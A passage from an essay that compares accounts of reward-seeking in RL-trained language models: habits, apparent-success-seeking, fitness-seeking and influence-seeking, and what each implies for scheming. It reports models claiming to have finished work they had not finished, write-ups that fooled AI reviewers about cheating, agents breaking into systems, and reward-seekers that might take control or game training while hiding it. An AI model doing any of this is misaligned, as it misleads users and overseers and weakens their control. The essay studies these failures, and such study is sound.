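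The inference from "pursues something" to "pursues reward" is weaker, because the network's choices don't show whether it is pursuing the lit lamp or the hidden reward. We could test this by adding a button that lights the lamp but gives no reward. If the button had been there during training, the network would have learned from the hidden reward not to press it. The training rewards don't determine what the network will do with a new button.

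RL² has a similar ambiguity, because the reward in its input is normally the quantity that training maximises. An agent that used this reward as evidence about the levers would make the same choices as one that valued the reward itself. But a visible reward at least gives the agent the same quantity to pursue in every task. When the reward is hidden, the agent has to work out what its tasks have in common or do without a common goal.

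### Trying to look successful

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), which draws mainly on one researcher's work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, reports that on large tasks that were hard to check, the models often stopped early, said they had finished, and left out or played down what was missing. This pattern doesn't fit a fixed habit or the pursuit of reward very well. In one small project, Opus 4.5 had to reproduce a published experiment and test some variations, but it skipped substantial parts and didn't mention this in its report.

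The models tended to skip the harder parts, especially where it wasn't immediately obvious whether they had done the work. When the researcher asked whether they had followed all the instructions, they typically admitted at once that they had not. If an AI reviewer pointed out a gap, they often called it future work or a known limitation, or cited time constraints that didn't exist. They were much more likely to do the work if a human user hinted at it.

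In an essay, Redwood Research calls this apparent-success-seeking. It attributes most of the behaviour to a mixture of motives and rules of thumb that scored well in training, and doubts that the models have a single, coherent goal of looking successful. It suggests that the behaviour comes from how hard-to-check tasks are graded. If a grader penalises visible errors more than missing work, an agent can score better by leaving out a part it might get wrong. Suppose a completed part gains 1 point if it is right and loses 2 points if it is visibly wrong, while an omission loses nothing because the grader seldom notices. The agent then scores higher on average by leaving out any part it has less than a two-thirds chance of getting right.

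Some write-ups convinced AI reviewers that a run had succeeded when the agent had cheated, occasionally even when the reviewers had been told to look for that kind of cheating. Runs in which the agent cheated looked better despite achieving less, so reviewers' scores could be a poor guide to real progress.

The evidence is informal, and the researcher's tasks were unusually long, difficult and autonomous. The researcher mentions reports that OpenAI's Codex oversells less, and sometimes can't tell whether a model was unwilling or unable. The researcher estimated about a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year, at least on comparable tasks, but expected it to persist where even experts struggle to judge the work. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated on Ozer and Nti's small programming tasks, but those tasks were easy to check, so the result doesn't show whether it oversells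 harder work.

### Habits and flexible pursuit

Another account distinguishes habits instilled by reward from flexible pursuit of reward. A habit continues even when it no longer serves a purpose, while an agent that flexibly pursues a goal changes its methods when it gets evidence that the old ones have stopped working.

Claude's tendency to draw attention to its own good conduct looks like a habit. When some users tell Claude that this irritates them, it can explain why the self-praise fails to impress them, then praise itself again a few paragraphs later. If it were pursuing the user's approval, it would stop. A narrow reward hack can also be a habit. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that marks every difficult test to be skipped, without considering how its work will be scored.

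The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face could not have done so by habit. If every training sandbox had the same flaw and an agent had learned a single command that exploited it, that command would fail on systems without the flaw, perhaps over and over. To break into an unfamiliar system, an agent has to notice why one attempt failed and adjust the next.

On this account, most of the annoying behaviour in everyday use is habit, and models flexibly pursue reward mainly in episodes that look graded, such as self-contained tasks with a definite measure of success. A conversation about how to structure a piece of software usually has no hidden answer and no score. If models pursued a grader's approval in every context, they would waste much of that conversation looking for a hidden answer. Many users find that they don't, and that the models are still very good at software design. If these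 users are right, the skills from RL carry over to ordinary work more readily than the ruthless pursuit of reward does.

Critics of the account point to some researchers' reports that models cheat fairly often in everyday coding. Defenders accept these reports, since the account allows for differences between users, but they classify many of the cases as habits. Critics also cite Højmark and colleagues as evidence that models adapt to what they believe the grader wants. Defenders accept this too, and claim only that the adaptation depends on context. The weaker rise in the grader gap on ordinary agentic coding exercises fits the account, though it may have other causes.

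A third objection is that software design skill may come directly from graded training, since developers can have one model grade another's designs against a rubric. Good design work in conversation would then be weaker evidence that skills spread from graded tasks to ungraded ones. Models may also have learned from such grading that doing what a reasonable user would want is the best way to score well in ordinary-looking conversations.

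The length of a run could also explain the pattern. Tasks that look graded tend to be long and autonomous, while users in conversation correct a model every few minutes. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving a model the same task and independently varying whether it sees a score and whether a human regularly corrects it. Developers have anecdotes about models that exploit a score but use better judgement when given the same criteria as a written description. These comparisons rarely control for the length of the run or the amount of human correction.

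The line between following a habit and pursuing a goal may also be less sharp than the account suggests. As training tasks become more varied, habits can depend on more features of the situation, and a large collection of such habits could be hard to distinguish from a goal.

### Guessing what the test is for

In psychology, demand characteristics are cues that let participants guess the purpose of a study and may lead them to behave as they think the researchers expect. A similar account of language models holds that they learn about benchmarks, reward models and alignment tests in pretraining. A model that recognises a test can then guess what it measures, and if the grader is imperfect, a good guess can get more reward than simply doing the task. RL then strengthens the guessing, even though the model had no prior desire for reward.

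This explains where the first thoughts about a grader come from, which the reinforcement view leaves open. It also fits the findings that o3 reasoned about tests more as capabilities training went on and that Mythos 5.1 already referred to graders before RL.

The demand-characteristics account predicts that a model will reason less about graders when nothing suggests a test, or when it has good reason to believe that no one is testing it. An agent with a fixed goal would keep pursuing that goal. But if guessing what graders reward becomes a general habit during RL, it may continue where it is no longer rewarded. A model that acts on such guesses is also already reward-seeking as Højmark and colleagues define it. The account therefore explains how reward-seeking could begin without a misaligned goal, but it doesn't rule out reward-seeking as the result.

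### Goals close to reward

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* asks which motives cause themselves to gain influence. Training strengthens motives that lead to high-scoring actions, which gives them more influence on the deployed model. Reward is one step in this causal chain, so a motive aimed at a nearby step may do equally well. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026) calls this family of motives fitness-seeking and argues that it is no less plausible than reward-seeking. The term excludes fixed tricks such as writing in the answers to faulty tests.

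One member of the family is the pursuit of reward over the whole episode. Another is the pursuit of return, which is the reward that follows a particular action, with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.5, and an agent can get either a reward of 0.6 now or a reward of 1 at the next step. The returns are 0.6 and 0.5, so an agent that pursues return takes the immediate reward, while an agent that pursues total reward over the episode waits. With a single outcome reward and no discounting, as in most LLM agent training, every action in an episode has the same return and the two agents behave identically.

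A third possibility is influence-seeking, in which a model tries to preserve its influence on how it behaves after release, even if it gets less reward. Redwood Research describes an "honest test" that could distinguish influence-seeking from reward-seeking. Developers would give a model real control of its own reward in a sealed environment and tell it the truth about the situation. A pure reward-seeker should take the reward, even though the developers may then retrain it, while an influence-seeker should decline. The test works only if the model believes what the developers tell it.

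It is less clear what a reward-seeker does when nobody is grading it. Suppose it thinks there is a probability p that its present work will receive a reward. The expected reward of an action a is

p × E[R | a, graded] + (1 − p) × 0

The probability p of being graded is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which action is best as long as it is above zero. A pure reward-seeker would therefore act as if it were being graded even when it thought this very unlikely. Its actions would depend on the grader it imagined, which might be hidden tests in a coding contest or a judge of helpfulness in a conversation. Good behaviour in everyday use is therefore compatible with reward-seeking, but it could also have other causes.

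### What would tell the accounts apart

The table adds two simpler possibilities: the agent has adopted passing tests as a goal, or it is wrong about what its developers want. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives an example of the second. An agent that loses reward for refusing to write in the answer to a faulty test may conclude that its developers wanted it to write in the answer, rather than come to value passing tests.

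| What training has produced | No feedback and no sign of a grader | Feedback that the agent knows is false | A grader that rewards what the task forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed habits | Habits continue, even where they are useless | Little change | Depends on which habit the situation triggers |
| A goal of passing tests | Looks for tests or writes some to pass | Still tries to get a pass | Breaks the rules if this helps it pass |
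| Apparent-success-seeking | Makes work look more complete than it is | Reports the result if it looks good | Aims for what will look successful |
| Flexible reward-seeking | Acts on the chance of a grader | Ignores the feedback unless it affects the score | Follows the grader |
| Influence-seeking | Acts so that developers will keep using it | Considers how its response will affect its future | Follows the grader only if this preserves its influence |
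| Guessing the purpose of a test | Does the task normally | Considers why the tester included it | Does what it thinks the tester is looking for |
| A mistaken belief about developers' wishes | Does what it believes they want | May think they want a pass anyway | Stops when it learns that they object |

No row fits all the evidence. Ozer and Nti stopped all cheating by telling models that the specification took priority, which counts against a fixed habit or an unconditional goal of passing tests. A mistaken belief would explain that result, but it doesn't explain as well why the late o3 checkpoint in *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* sometimes followed the grader after explicit instructions not to. That checkpoint also kept or broke its promise depending on what it believed the grader rewarded, which a simple habit can't explain. Overselling that persists after a user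 objects looks more like habit. These results come from different models and tasks, so training may well have produced several of these habits, goals and beliefs, even within one model.

### One general goal or many local ones

The comparison with RL² suggests a reason to expect a mixture. When an agent sees its reward, the rule "do more of whatever raised this number" is useful in every task, so training on each task strengthens it. When the agent sees environment feedback instead, it might learn to remove compiler errors in one setting, satisfy tests in another and please users in a third, without forming a goal that covers all three.

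But an agent can also apply the same routine to every kind of feedback, without needing a common signal, by first finding out what counts as success in the current task. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that the late checkpoint reasoned at length about what the environment was really about in nearly any interaction, and that similar reasoning appeared in ordinary chat.

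*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives arguments for and against expecting training to favour a general motive to score well over habits and narrower motives. An agent in a new environment has no habits suited to it but may be able to work out what would score well. Training then strengthens the general motive that led it to do so. However, developers may use only a few kinds of reward function, such as tests and a single judging model. One local motive for each could then earn nearly as much reward as a general one. Habits also require less reasoning, which favours them if training penalises long answers.

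*Physics of RL* (March 2026) turns the argument for a general motive into a simplified mathematical model. In each attempt, the agent either reasons about reward or relies on a local skill. The approach that earns more reward becomes more common, and the agent gets better at the approaches it uses. What it learns in one environment partly carries over to others.

Training in more environments favors reasoning about reward over local skills if that reasoning transfers better between environments. Suppose that practicing reasoning about reward in one environment gives 20% as much benefit in every other environment, while practicing a local skill gives only 2%. With N environments and equal practice in each, the total benefit per environment is 1 + 0.2(N − 1) for reasoning about reward and 1 + 0.02(N − 1) for the local skill. The two improve equally fast with one environment, but with 101 the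 totals are 21 and 3, so reasoning about reward improves seven times as fast.

In the simulations, more varied training made reward-seeking more likely to prevail, even if it was rare at first. Under one set of assumptions, each tenfold reduction in the initial probability of reward-seeking multiplied the number of environments needed by about the same factor.

The result depends on the assumptions that reasoning about reward gives an advantage in skill on average and that it transfers at least as well as local skills do. *Physics of RL* also treats the two approaches as separate, although an agent that reasons about its grader still needs to know how to program. The essay presents its model as a source of hypotheses and proposes experiments to measure this transfer in real language models. A comment on the essay points out that arithmetic also transfers widely but isn't reward-seeking, so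 a routine can be general without being aimed at a grader.

The routine "find out what counts as success here" has the same problem, because a conscientious programmer also follows it by working out what the client needs. An agent that serves the user and an agent that serves the grader would ask many of the same questions, and would behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the user wants. Training favours the agent that serves the grader only where the grader rewards something the user doesn't want and the agent discovers it. The quality of the grader may therefore matter more than whether the agent has one general routine or many local ones.

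Where the two agree on nearly every task, the goal a model learns may depend on how it starts out. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates a rich-get-richer effect, in which the strategies a model tries early shape the solution it ends up with. The reward doesn't fully specify the model's reasoning, so two models with the same reward could acquire different goals because one began RL inclined to think about graders and the other about users.

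Developers can use this dependence by changing the training instructions to permit the behaviour that the flawed reward encourages, a technique called inoculation prompting. A model told that it may pass the tests by any means is following instructions when it exploits the tests. Training then puts less pressure on it to become disobedient.

Hiding the reward removes one simple general goal, because the agent has no number to pursue, but a language model could still form a more abstract goal, such as satisfying the grader. An agent with that goal has to guess what each grader rewards, and its guesses will vary and sometimes be wrong. From outside, its single goal could look like many local ones. Researchers could test for such a goal by giving an agent a new form of feedback and explaining in a document what the feedback means. An agent with the general goal could adapt at once, while an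 agent with only local habits would need training to respond well.

### What the accounts imply for scheming

A schemer performs well in training as a means to some further goal, usually one that long-term power would help it achieve, whereas a reward-seeker may want nothing beyond a high score. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026) argues that this makes most fitness-seekers safer than schemers, because developers could often satisfy them with few resources and copies of the same model would have little reason to cooperate. For instance, a reward-seeker monitoring another copy would probably report that copy's misbehaviour if reporting earned a reward.

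These differences could disappear over time. A copy that adopts an ambitious goal during a long task might spread it to other copies through shared memory. A sufficiently capable reward-seeker might take control to guarantee its reward. Influence-seekers are closest to schemers from the start, because both have a reason to hide behaviour that would lead developers to withdraw or retrain them.

Fixed habits can't carry out a long-term plan, although a mixture of motives could include an ambitious one. Redwood Research doesn't regard apparent-success-seeking as intentional sabotage, but is concerned about its effect on safety research, where bad work is hard to recognise. Poor rewards could also lead to scheming. If training rewards gaming but developers release only models that behave well in use, this favours models that game their training and hide it elsewhere. Some of these could be schemers,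 but a model that has learned different behaviour for different contexts would also be selected.

If models are only guessing what tests are for, they need no hidden goal, but good results on an alignment test are less informative whether or not they have one. The context account doesn't rule out scheming, even though the clearest misbehaviour has come from episodes that look graded, where we would expect a schemer to behave best. A schemer might instead exploit a grader during training, because a low score could lead training to change its goals.

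Honest tests could provide better evidence, but only if developers don't train against the results. If a reward-seeker lost reward each time it accepted such an offer, it might keep its goal and learn to distrust the offers.
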